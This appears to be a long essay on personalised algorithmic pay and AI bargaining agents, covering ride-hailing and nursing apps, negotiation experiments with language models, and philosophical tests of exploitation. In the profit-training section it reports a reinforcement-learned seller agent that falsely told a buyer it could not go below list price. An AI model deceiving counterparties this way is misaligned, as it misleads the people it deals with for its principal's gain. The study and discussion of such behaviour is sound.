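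Suppose Uber offers two drivers the same four trips of equal length, at $8, $10, $12 and $14. One driver accepts all four and averages $11. The other refuses anything below $11 and averages $13. Anyone who sees only the completed trips might conclude that Uber pays the second driver $2 more per trip for the same work, although both drivers received the same offers.

Suppose each of these trips used to pay a flat $12. Under variable pay, the willing driver earns $1 less per trip and the choosy driver earns $1 more. Average pay per trip could fall, pay gaps would widen, and the drivers who refuse least would lose most. Showing drivers the amount before they accept makes it easier for them to be choosy. Lyft also changed pay and information together in 2024, when it guaranteed drivers a minimum share of what riders pay and showed them their estimated earnings for each ride upfront. *Platform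 Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) studies this policy.

Kala's abstract describes the results as "consistent with" Uber learning drivers' reservation wages, which is fair. The same results would also be consistent with Uber learning nothing about individual drivers, who choose as they please.

Uber's earlier pay system shows that earnings can differ between groups even when one formula applies to everyone. Dubal discusses a study of more than a million American drivers, co-written by an Uber economist, which found that women earned about 7 per cent less than men. Neither the pay formula nor the system for assigning trips took account of gender. The study attributed the gap to differences in driving speed, experience on the platform, and where and when people drove. Dubal objects that a company which chooses to reward speed is responsible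 for the results, and calls the outcome discrimination. This is a reasonable argument about fairness, but it concerns a formula that pays everyone by the same rules. A firm that pays women less because it estimates that they would accept less is doing something different, even if the pay gap is the same.

The Oxford data contain one piece of evidence against large personal differences in pay. In a model trained and tested on trips from 2024, after the switch to dynamic pay, details of the trip explained 89 per cent of the variation in pay. The figure for 2022, before the switch, was 86 per cent. Pay therefore still depends mostly on the trip, but the remaining 11 per cent could include personal differences. If the standard deviation of pay between trips were £8, for example, the standard deviation of the unexplained part would be about £2.65, so a personal discount of a pound or two on every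 trip could go unnoticed.

Researchers need to see the offers drivers receive, including those they refuse, to separate differences in offers from differences in drivers' choices. In 2023 two brothers who drove for Uber opened the app in the same room and filmed what it showed them. WFDD (2023), an American public radio station, reported that the jobs were nearly identical but Uber offered one brother slightly more. This is better evidence that offers differ between drivers than any average of completed trips. But it involves just two people, and Uber may have been testing prices at random, as Instacart did with groceries, or the jobs may have differed in a way the app didn't show.

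Doing this on a larger scale doesn't require a laboratory, but it is awkward. The union in Colorado wanted to study bonus offers but gave up because each offer stays on the screen for only 15 to 30 seconds, often while the driver is driving, so capturing it is tedious and can be dangerous. Consumer Reports has run paired tests from the passenger's side, in which volunteers in Portland, Oregon, bought the same rides at the same time, but it did not control for the supply of drivers or for differences in arrival times.

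A convincing test would randomly assign half of a large group of volunteer drivers to refuse every trip below a certain rate for a month, while the other half accepted trips as usual. Afterwards, drivers from both halves would sit side by side and record what the app offered them for the same trips. If those who had refused more got higher offers, Uber's algorithm would be learning from refusals. Random assignment matters because drivers who choose to refuse a lot may also differ in skill, location or car. Uber could answer the question much more easily by releasing its records of offers and refusals.

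Even that test could miss one form of personalisation. Suppose Uber pays $9 for a certain trip whoever takes it, but offers it first to the driver most likely to accept. Every driver offered the trip would see the same pay, but drivers with low reservation wages would end up with more of the badly paid trips. The chief executive's remark about the right trip for the right driver would fit this practice. To detect it, researchers would have to compare all the trips offered to similar drivers in the same place at the same time. This example shows why a definition of algorithmic wage discrimination should include decisions about who gets which work, as Dubal's does.

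### Beyond ride-hailing

Other employers can now buy tools that work similarly. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, audited 500 vendors of AI tools for managing workers. According to Sheera (2026), *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data to See How Low a Wage You'll Accept*, it concluded that vendors are taking the ride-hailing pay model into other sectors. Like the Federal Trade Commission's study of surveillance pricing, this audit can show what is on sale, but not how many employers use a particular feature or what they offered any worker.

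Not all algorithmic pay involves personalised offers, though the two are easy to confuse. Dubal distinguishes pay that depends only on productivity, which is more common in ordinary employment, from pay that also uses supply, demand and personal data to keep labour costs down. Amazon's delivery contractors show how productivity systems can go wrong. These small firms need bonuses from Amazon to cover repairs and wages, and Amazon calculates the bonuses partly from AI cameras in their vans. The cameras have marked drivers down when other cars cut in front of them, and these mistakes cost the firms money. But Amazon is scoring how people drive, which doesn't require estimating the lowest pay they would accept.

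Dubal argues that algorithmic wage discrimination has already reached health care, citing a company that calls its product "Uber for Hospitals". The software assigns tasks to porters and nurses and evaluates their performance. An employer could use those evaluations to set pay, but assigning a porter to the nearest patient does not in itself set the porter's pay.

Dubal and Wells (2026), in *Life Under the Algorithm*, describe a more advanced system from a worker's point of view. The worker, Elena, wakes to a message saying that her base rate of $31.40 an hour has been cut by $2.10. The week before, the base rate was $33, and the week before that $35. The message lists her recent attendance, "performance signals" and the local supply of labour as the reasons. Elena has no supervisor to call and cannot check any of this. Her pay is set individually, but none of the listed reasons is an estimate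 of what she would accept. The "performance signals" could include such an estimate, or the cut could simply be a penalty for missing shifts.

The most alarming claim about personalised pay concerns nursing apps, on which hospitals and care homes post shifts for nurses to pick up. Critics say the apps look up how much debt a nurse has and offer less to those who owe more. This would make economic sense, since the worker with an overdue bill in the screening game accepted a much lower opening wage than the patient one. Firms can buy personal data, so an app could be built to do what the critics describe.

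That does not show that an app does it. The Oxford audit and the FairFare records contain nothing about drivers' debts, and neither covers nurses. A study of vendors' products doesn't reveal what an individual nurse was offered. According to Sheera's account of the Equitable Growth study, Uber and Lyft track how often people find work through the app and at what wage, but this is information about their behaviour on the platform, not their debts. The claim about debt may be true, but it needs evidence from actual offers.

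Lower offers to indebted nurses would not prove that an app uses credit records either. Nurses with debts probably accept badly paid shifts more often, so an app that learned only from acceptances would soon offer them less. To separate the two explanations, researchers could recruit nurses with similar qualifications and very different debts, have them open new accounts, and compare the first offers they receive for the same shift at the same moment. A new account has no history of acceptances, so if the indebted nurses still got consistently lower offers, the app would have to be using something other than past acceptances.

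## How much can today's AI agents extract in a negotiation?

Understanding the other party and using that understanding to get a better deal are separate skills, and experiments show that an AI agent can have one without the other. An app that knew about a nurse's debts, for example, would still have to use that knowledge to negotiate a lower wage. In most of these experiments, AI agents bargained with each other, which lets researchers run thousands of negotiations and know both sides' reservation values exactly, but doesn't show how people would respond to the same tactics.

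### Knowing what the buyer wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tested the two skills separately in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026). They had pairs of AI agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the delivery date, the colour, the warranty and the value of the buyer's old car in part exchange. Each agent had its own private weights for how much each term mattered. The researchers scored every deal for each side, from 0 for the worst terms it could accept to 1 for its ideal.

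In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Their instructions explained how to use it: demand something in return for every concession, and offer just enough to get a deal. These are the average scores from 100 negotiations of each kind, using Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

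| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss is less than two and may be. The safest conclusion is that the list did not help the seller. Scores moved in the same directions with another model, DeepSeek-R1, where the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

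The sellers had understood the list. The researchers used a language model to read the agents' private reasoning and compare their beliefs about the other side with the truth. By the middle of a negotiation, informed agents were right about 70 per cent of the time, although sellers were slower than buyers to bring up what they knew.

But the sellers mostly used the information to move their offers towards what the buyer wanted, and they got little in return. When the two sides preferred different options, such as different models or interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior charged almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also made the agents write down, before each offer,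 something to give and something to ask for in return. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent and made the deals no more efficient.

AI agents may still be able to exploit what they know. The list ranked the buyer's priorities but left out the buyer's reservation value, so the sellers never knew how far they could push. The instructions also told both agents that "Making a deal is important!", which may have encouraged sellers to give way. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may succeed where they failed.

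### Haggling over a single price

General-purpose models can take much more when they negotiate only over price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament among five of them. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side knew the product's past price range and its own reservation price, but not the other side's. The seller named a price first, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds.

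The best bargainer was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. When a profitable deal was possible and the two sides agreed, o3 took 77 per cent of the surplus as seller and 47 per cent as buyer. Sellers went first, which helps any seller, but DeepSeek-V3 got only 50 per cent as seller. As seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then lowered its price faster. It still closed 96 per cent of the possible deals.

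An agent that bargains this way doesn't need an estimate of the buyer's limit when it starts. It can open high with everyone and let each buyer's resistance determine how far the price falls, so different buyers pay different prices. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model that made large concessions early, did worst of the buyers against o3. It kept 12 per cent of the surplus, while a second copy of o3 in the same position kept 32 per cent. With $12 to divide, that would be $1.40 and $3.90. Despite its quick concessions, Gemini 2.5 Flash also had the lowest success rate of any buyer in closing deals.

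Hard bargaining can also push the other side past its reservation value. For 200 of the products, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would lose money for at least one side. In 11.5 per cent of these negotiations, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss. The theory in the earlier sections assumes that nobody accepts an offer worse than their reservation value.

### What training on profit does

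The models in the tournament had no special training in bargaining. A firm can train an agent further by rewarding it for making money. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model than the one in the car experiment.

The selling agent had one item and three possible buyers, all AI models. One buyer had a budget of 40 to 55 per cent of the list price, another 65 to 80 per cent, and the richest 100 to 115 per cent. The seller didn't know which buyer had which budget. Every buyer opened with an offer of 25 to 30 per cent of the list price, whatever its budget, so the opening offers revealed very little. The seller could send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it couldn't bargain at length with all three.

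The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the choices that earned a higher reward more likely. If the seller made a deal, its reward was

(price − cost)/(list price − cost)

up to a maximum of 1. It earned 0 if there was no deal, and −1 if it offered or accepted a price below cost or broke the rules of the format. The buyer's gain did not count, and neither did the truth of what the seller told the buyers.

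Over 72 rounds of training, the agent's behaviour changed in three phases. For the first 12 rounds it mainly learned not to sell at a loss, which it had been trying to do in about a quarter of negotiations. From round 12 to round 30 it learned to close deals. Its success rate rose from 46 to 62 per cent, but it sold close to cost, to whichever buyer was easiest to satisfy, and it contacted fewer buyers than before. After round 30 it began to hold out for the list price and to try more of the buyers before it settled. Nobody had programmed these tactics, and the agent learned them because they earned more. The share it captured of the margin between cost and list price rose from about 7 to 68 per cent, and the share of its deals that went to the richest buyer rose from 56 to 97 per cent.

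One test item was a bag for a pushchair, with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The trained seller falsely told one buyer that it could not accept less than the list price, then held the same price with the other two. It returned to the buyer whose offers were rising, from $10.45 to $18 and then $32.50, and accepted the last one. That buyer had a budget of $38.37, so the buyer gained $5.87 and the seller $13.75, or 70 per cent of the surplus. The reward was higher, at 0.85, because its formula uses the list price instead of the buyer's budget. Before training, the same model had talked to only one buyer and sold the bag for $19, a gain of 25 cents.

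Liu and colleagues compared the trained seller with 12 untrained models on 128 products that it had not seen in training. They then made the test less like the training, with five buyers, random budgets and opening offers that the buyers chose themselves. These are the results for three of the sellers:

| Test | Seller | Margin captured when a deal closed | Deals closed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
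| Three buyers | Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.70 | 83% | 0.58 |
| Three buyers | The same model, untrained | 0.05 | 36% | −0.15 |
| Three buyers | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.18 | 68% | 0.12 |
| Five buyers | Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 71% | 0.54 |
| Five buyers | The same model, untrained | 0.19 | 74% | 0.06 |
| Five buyers | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.42 | 95% | 0.40 |

In the three-buyer test, no untrained model captured more than 0.19 of the margin, although some were many times larger than the trained model. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly every buyer but sold to the richest only 38 per cent of the time, while the trained model sold to the richest in 99.5 per cent of its deals.

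The five-buyer test is probably closer to a real market, and the trained seller's lead is much smaller there. When buyers chose their own opening offers, the richest buyer made the highest offer 64 per cent of the time, so an untrained model could do fairly well by following the highest offer. The trained seller still earned about a third more than GPT-5.1, but it closed about a quarter fewer deals. In closing fewer deals, it behaved more like a monopolist that charges everyone the same price than like a firm that knows every buyer's limit.

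When a seller has only one item, finding the richest buyer is not wasteful, because the item goes to whoever values it most. An employer with one shift to fill could presumably train an agent the same way, to keep offering several workers a low wage until the one with the lowest reservation wage accepts.

Training on profit doesn't always work so well. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller versions of Qwen3 in two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned the models to imitate DeepSeek-R1, using transcripts of it bargaining with itself. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus. For example, the smaller model's share as a seller against GPT-4.1 rose from 33 to 61 per cent.

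But the larger model became so selective as a seller that it closed only 49 per cent of possible deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97 per cent. It would have needed about 78 per cent of the surplus in each deal to earn as much as before. The fine-tuned sellers took between 51 and 68 per cent, depending on the price range, so the larger model earned less overall. Reinforcement learning then raised its success rate to 99 per cent, but its share of the surplus fell to 40 per cent, almost the same as at the start.

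The two studies may have reached different results because they rewarded their agents differently. Bergemann and colleagues gave an agent zero for profit whether it walked away or accepted a loss, and more than zero for any profitable deal. They think this taught the models to close deals at almost any price. The seller with several buyers lost a point for selling below cost, and could turn to another buyer when one held out. The models and their opponents also differed, so the two studies can't show which difference mattered most.

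### Patience as a setting

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to see whether the more patient side gets more of the surplus, as it does in Rubinstein's bargaining model. The researchers told both agents how quickly delay would shrink each side's gain. A side with a patience of 0.9 lost 10 per cent of its gain with each extra round, and a side with a patience of 0.4 lost 60 per cent.

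These announced numbers explained 90 per cent of the differences in the split that the researchers produced by varying the conditions. The models' capability, the buyer's type and who went first explained the other 10 per cent. These percentages don't account for differences between companies' models. When each company's models bargained among themselves, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's.

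A firm can set its AI agent's patience in the agent's instructions, whereas a worker's patience depends on things like savings and when the rent is due. A firm that badly needs a driver tonight can tell its agent to bargain as though it could wait a month. The best level of patience varied with the model and its role, so the firm would have to experiment.

The effect might be smaller against a person. In the experiment, each agent knew how patient the other was. A courier would have to guess the firm's patience from how its agent bargained, and might not believe that the firm could wait. The firm could also lose deals it needed if its agent waited too long.

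### When one side has the better agent

If people had agents of their own, the outcome would depend partly on how good those agents were. In the experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let its Claude models buy and sell real belongings for them in December 2025. Claude asked each person what they wanted to trade and at what price, and their agent then negotiated in an office chat channel without further human help. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

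The company also ran three other versions of the market, without exchanging the goods. In two of them, a random half of the participants had Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, as their agent, and the rest had the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5. Many items sold in more than one version, so their prices could be compared directly. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These amounts are 13 and 12 per cent of the average price of about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

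The gap could be larger as a share of the surplus. If a seller would take $15 for an item and a buyer would pay $25, they have $10 to divide, and a $2.68 gap is more than a quarter of that.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, with $100 each from their employer, so they may have cared less about a few dollars than people trading to pay a bill. Even so, a bad deal is hard to spot when an agent did the bargaining and the price looks normal.

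Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard, while others didn't want their colleagues to see them as hagglers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect on sellers' earnings. Aggressive buyers paid no less.

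*The Automated but Risky Game* also compared stronger and weaker agents in simulated consumer markets. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than they would have with an agent as good as the seller's, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 per cent of their profit. These figures are closer than they look, because the first is a percentage of the price and the second is a percentage of profit. If a shop buys something for $85 and sells it for $100, cutting the price by 2 per cent reduces its profit by 13 per cent.

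A weak agent can accept such bad terms that its user might be better off bargaining alone. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations, compared with less than 1 per cent for the stronger groups.

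The more capable model doesn't always get the larger share, though. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most powerful model in that study, kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when selling to the best models from OpenAI and Google. A consumer who picked an agent by its scores on general tests could end up with a poor bargainer.

### What people offer to an AI, and accept from one

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people in the United States with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with specially written Bayesian programs. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each group was all human, all one language model or all Bayesian, so no person bargained with an AI. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, and no player knew the others' values.

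The Bayesian programs started with every possible set of values and, after each acceptance or refusal, ruled out those that didn't fit. This is a more elaborate version of learning a worker's reservation wage from one refused offer. The programs asked for more chips than they gave, and other players often refused, but their groups achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the highest possible total gain. In the version with three colours, people reached 59 per cent and GPT-4o 62 per cent. People mostly proposed swapping roughly equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more than they asked for.

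Qian and colleagues' percentages measure each group's total gain, not how much one player took from another, so they don't show how much a Bayesian program would win from a person. The programs refused only trades that would lose them money, but people also turn down offers they find unfair, so a person might well refuse even more of a Bayesian program's proposals than the programs did.

In an Osaka experiment by Fu and colleagues in March 2026, 26 people bargained with each other and 52 bargained live with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for ten rounds each. In every round, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, which the second player could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player refused the counteroffer, they made a final offer. Each refusal reduced the value of the points by 40 per cent for the first player and by 60 per cent for the second.

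If both players care only about their own points, the first player has a very strong position. In the last stage, the first player can claim all 100 points, which are worth 60 to that player one stage earlier. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 in the middle stage and keep 40, which is worth only 16 to the second player at the start. So the first player should open by offering 16.

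GPT-5.4 offered people exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. People offered an average of 42 to other people and 38 to the AI. The model therefore asked for about as much as a person would in its position, and much less than it could get in theory. But these results come from a model whose prompt explained the game. They don't show what an agent trained on profit would demand, or how many people would accept an offer of 16.

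People were about as willing to take an unequal offer from the AI as from a person. They accepted 86 per cent of the AI's opening offers below 50 points and 85 per cent of such offers from people. In a third version of the experiment, where the points the AI won could go to another participant, people accepted 98 per cent of such offers.

This last figure may matter most for firms, since their agents always bargain for somebody. If people are reluctant to refuse an offer because refusing would hurt someone else, a firm could benefit by reminding them who gets the money. But sympathy for a fellow participant may not extend to a large company. The participants also weren't told that the AI they were bargaining with might be earning money for someone else. They had to infer this from knowing that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings.

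Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin in which people bargained over imagined purchases. People made smaller adjustments in their counteroffers when the other side was an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds. If this also holds for real purchases, a seller might gain just by saying that an algorithm had worked out the price.

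Chen and Huang had people play retailers who bought stock from AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled bargaining between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange formal offers. So chat may not be what makes an AI agent dangerous, and it may help people by letting them explain why an offer is too low.

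### Bots already at work

Walmart uses bargaining agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Liu and colleagues point out that this gets round the limited capacity of human purchasing teams. The online clothes shop ASOS has used a bot called Nibble to haggle with shoppers. On Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, a bot called FishBargain bargains for individual sellers rather than for a firm.

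The people facing these bots differ in how easily they can walk away. An ASOS shopper can close the page and buy a similar jacket elsewhere. A small supplier that sells most of its output to Walmart has much worse alternatives, so even an agent that bargains no better than a human buyer could get a good price from it.

The discount a bot wins does not measure how much surplus it takes. Suppose a supplier makes $10 profit on a $100 order. If Walmart's agent gets the price down to $98 and changes nothing else, it takes a fifth of that profit. If it also offers to pay two months sooner, saving the supplier $3 in interest, the supplier ends up $1 better off. Walmart may be better off too, if it can borrow more cheaply than the supplier. An agent that can discuss several terms at once could find more deals like this, although the sellers in the car experiment were poor at getting anything in return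 for their concessions.

Bots in use today may also bargain less aggressively than they could. Liu and colleagues describe current tools, such as the one that drafts replies for sellers on Facebook Marketplace, as built mainly to keep conversations running smoothly. A firm that wanted to extract more would not have to wait for a better model, since training on profit greatly improved the results of a fairly small one.

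## When is taking most of the gain exploitation?

In the five-worker example, the worker with a reservation wage of $10 earns $18 if the firm pays a single wage, and $10.01 if it makes personalised offers. The work is worth $30 to the firm, so with the personalised offer it keeps almost the whole surplus. But nobody forced the worker to accept, and the worker still gains one cent, so it isn't obvious what, if anything, the firm has done wrong.

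The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. The victim may still benefit, though less than they would from a fair deal. Philosophers disagree about what makes a deal unfair, and the split of the surplus is a poor guide. Suppose a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. This looks like exploitation, even though a hiker who values staying alive at $1 million gets 99.9 per cent of the gain. If we instead measure the split from reservation values, the seller takes the whole gain from a hiker who has only $1,000, because reservation values depend on what people can afford as well as on what they need.

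### Can a deal be worse than no deal?

The firm might argue that it has no duty to hire anyone and that the worker is better off with $10.01 than with no job, so offering $10.01 can't be worse than offering nothing. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called this the non-worseness claim. It applies only to deals that both sides accept freely, that benefit them both and that harm nobody else. The blog post *Exploitation, Social Justice* quotes Joan Robinson's similar thought that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared to that of "not being exploited at all".

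Most philosophers who write about exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt the nonworseness claim. Faraci (2019) argues in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* that people who accept it confuse how good an outcome is with how wrong an act is. Many people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five, although more people would survive. Similarly, a badly paid job may be better than no job, but the employer may still act wrongly by offering it, because the employer could have paid more. A government or a customer may not be able to raise the pay. If anything they did would make the employer withdraw the job, perhaps they should not interfere, even though the employer is acting wrongly.

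Another reply is that if exploiting people in need is no worse than ignoring them, ignoring them may be worse than we thought. This reply also has a drawback. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, warns that we seem to need a very demanding view of morality to avoid concluding that we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them.

The non-worseness claim compares a personalised offer with no deal, but often the firm would have made a deal without the personal data. Here it would have hired this worker at $18 and made $12. The worker loses $7.99 because the firm changed how it sets pay. The claim defends the offers to the $22 and $26 workers much better, because the firm would not otherwise have hired them.

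### Four tests

A second case helps show where the tests of exploitation disagree. Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, imagines two people who want a gallon of milk. Bill would pay up to $20 and Alex up to $4. At the usual price of $5, only Bill buys. With personalised prices, the shop charges Bill $20 and Alex $4. Let's say Bill is rich.

Wertheimer's benchmark is the price the two sides would reach in a competitive market, with neither under undue pressure or short of information. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because that was the market price there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100, because that price would be based on one person's trouble rather than the market.

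By this test the firm exploits the $10 worker, since competition would push the wage up to $30. But it also exploits everyone it pays $18, and the shop exploits Bill. Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* explains that Wertheimer's test takes no account of how well off the two sides are. The test also relies heavily on competitive markets to set fair terms. If thousands of people compete for a few unskilled jobs, the competitive wage may be too low to live on, yet paying it would not count as exploitation.

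A different approach is based on the person's need. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that we exploit people if we profit from dealing with them without making sure that their basic needs are met. Robert Goodin argues that we should not press our advantage against vulnerable people, whatever made them vulnerable. On this approach, it matters why the worker would accept $10. The firm is profiting from need if the rent is due and nobody else is hiring, but not if the worker is a comfortable student who quite likes the job. Bill is not in need either, so on this approach he needs no protection.

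Sample and Snyder's version is hard to apply to small deals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how much a customer should pay for one apple to meet the stallholder's needs, and how long the payment should meet them for. It also points out that two rich people can trade a yacht at an unfair price. Goodin's version is easier for a firm to follow, because an agent that doesn't know who is desperate can't charge them more for being desperate.

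Nicholas Vrousalis argues that the wrong in exploitation is domination. On his view, a firm exploits people when it uses its power over them to make them enrich it, even if the price is fair. Vrousalis (2019) calls the result one-sided service. The $10 worker has a strong complaint if one platform provides most of their income and can send them less work when they refuse an offer. The complaint is weaker if they have three other apps open. Bill probably has no such complaint about the price of milk, but he could have one against a shop that controlled something he couldn't do without.

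Richard Arneson objects that using someone's weakness is not always wrong. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger, but if the price is fair, the customer seems to have no complaint. In our example, domination alone also doesn't explain why paying the $10 worker $10.01 seems worse than paying $18, because the firm has the same power over the worker either way.

The last test is whether the person's consent was valid. In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson (2024) argues that an unfair deal wrongs someone only if their consent is invalid because of fraud, coercion, or pressure that stops them thinking clearly. Ferguson had an old smartwatch worth about $75 and thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it away instead. Ferguson asks why people who may give away their property or labour can't also agree to sell it for too little.

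An agent that tells the $10 worker "this job never pays more than $10" fails this test if the statement is false. A shop that lets Bill wrongly believe everyone pays $20 also fails. But if the firm just offers $10.01, the worker knows what they are agreeing to. They don't know the job is worth $30 to the firm, but people often know things the other side doesn't, and profiting from that isn't always unfair.

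Relying on consent is a problem because honesty may not remove the objection. Steinberg imagines a shop that writes to tell Bill it has calculated the most he would pay for some DVDs, $40, and will charge him that. Bill now knows how the shop set the price and will probably be more annoyed. A worker with no other job may also have to take a bad offer that they understand perfectly. Ferguson thinks coercion best explains what is wrong in most such cases. But the employer is coercing the worker only if leaving them without the job would itself be wrong, which is hard to show when the employer had no duty to hire them.

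These are the verdicts on the two cases:

| Test | Worker who gets $10.01 | Rich buyer who pays $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | Exploitation | Exploitation |
| Need | Exploitation if need explains the $10 | Not exploitation |
| Domination | Exploitation if the worker depends on the firm | Probably not exploitation |
| Deception or invalid consent | Exploitation if the firm lied or coerced the worker | Exploitation if the shop misled the buyer |

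### What efficiency can justify

With personalised offers, the $22 and $26 workers get hired and Alex gets some milk. A ban would hurt these people, who may already be worse off than the people it would protect. Steinberg also defends personalised prices on grounds of equality. At a single price of $5, Bill keeps $15 of surplus that he can spend on something else. Under personalised prices, he loses that surplus and Alex can afford the milk.

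In *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?*, Mazreka, Verhagen and colleagues (2025) extended an earlier model in which personalised prices had been ethically better than a single price, and found that the result depended crucially on the parameters. The argument for personalised prices also tends to reverse for pay, because a seller takes the most from buyers who would pay a lot, who are often rich, while an employer takes the most from workers who would accept very little, who are often poor.

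Steinberg opposes personalised prices despite their benefits, because if every seller charges people the most they would pay, there is no point in shopping around and consumers no longer gain from having a market. This is a good argument against personalised prices set by a monopoly, or by a few sellers that don't really compete. It is weaker where sellers compete for the same buyer, since personalised prices can then be lower than a single price would be.

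The efficiency defence is also limited, because it gives a reason to raise some offers above the single wage but not to lower others below it. Suppose the firm keeps paying $18 to the three workers it already employs and makes personal offers of $22 and $26 to the other two. All five now have jobs, no worker loses anything, and the firm earns $48, which is $12 more than with a single wage. Cutting the first two workers' pay to $10 and $14 would earn the firm another $12 but create no new jobs.

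The firm could share the gain in this way, but nothing in the example makes it do so. Once it stops posting a single wage, it is also hard for anyone to know what that wage would have been. Some businesses, though, can't afford to share. If this one had fixed costs of $50, it would lose money even at $48, and could stay open only by leaving the five workers no more than $10 of the $60 between them. The choice would then be between poor offers and no jobs, and the non-worseness claim would regain much of its force.

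In *The market as a public space*, Sugden (2025) accepts the same point about prices. If Bill and Alex were the only customers and supplying them cost $22 in total, no single price would cover the cost. Charging Bill $18.50 and Alex $3.50 would cover it and still leave both with a small gain. But Sugden thinks sellers can often get a similar result by setting different prices for different options instead of different people. A railway can charge more at peak times, and an online shop can charge more for fast delivery, provided anyone can choose the cheaper option.

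Sugden therefore argues for a presumption in favour of public offers, though other considerations, such as discounts for people on low incomes, can outweigh it. When department stores introduced price tags in the second half of the nineteenth century, customers could look around without worrying that showing interest would raise the price. They could also compare shops and learn what a good deal looked like. Sugden writes about consumers, but employers could make public offers too, such as higher pay for night shifts that anyone can apply for. This works only if the workers who want more money are also willing to work at night.

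### Equal work and unpredictable pay

Dubal also objects to algorithmic pay for a reason that doesn't depend on how much workers earn on average. Suppose two couriers do the same work and both average $20 an hour. One earns that rate every week, while the other earns $12 an hour in some weeks and $28 in others, and can't find out why. The second courier can't plan, can't tell whether a bad week was their own fault, and can't check that the firm has paid them correctly. Dubal argues that such pay conflicts with long-standing legal ideas of a fair wage and with the spirit of equal pay for equal work.

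None of the four tests clearly covers this. The complaint is that workers don't know the rate and can't work out what they are owed. Salespeople on commission can, though their pay also varies from week to week. Dubal wants the law to restrict such pay and not let workers waive the restriction. Ferguson's argument about consent doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only whether the firm wrongs the worker. Ferguson thinks that whether outsiders may interfere depends on the effect on workers' welfare as a whole.

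### Where contract law draws the line

Courts in many common-law countries can refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable, meaning roughly that it is too unfair to uphold. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), an American appeal court looked for an "absence of meaningful choice" for one party together with terms that unreasonably favoured the other. Most American courts still require some degree of both, so one-sided terms alone are usually not enough.

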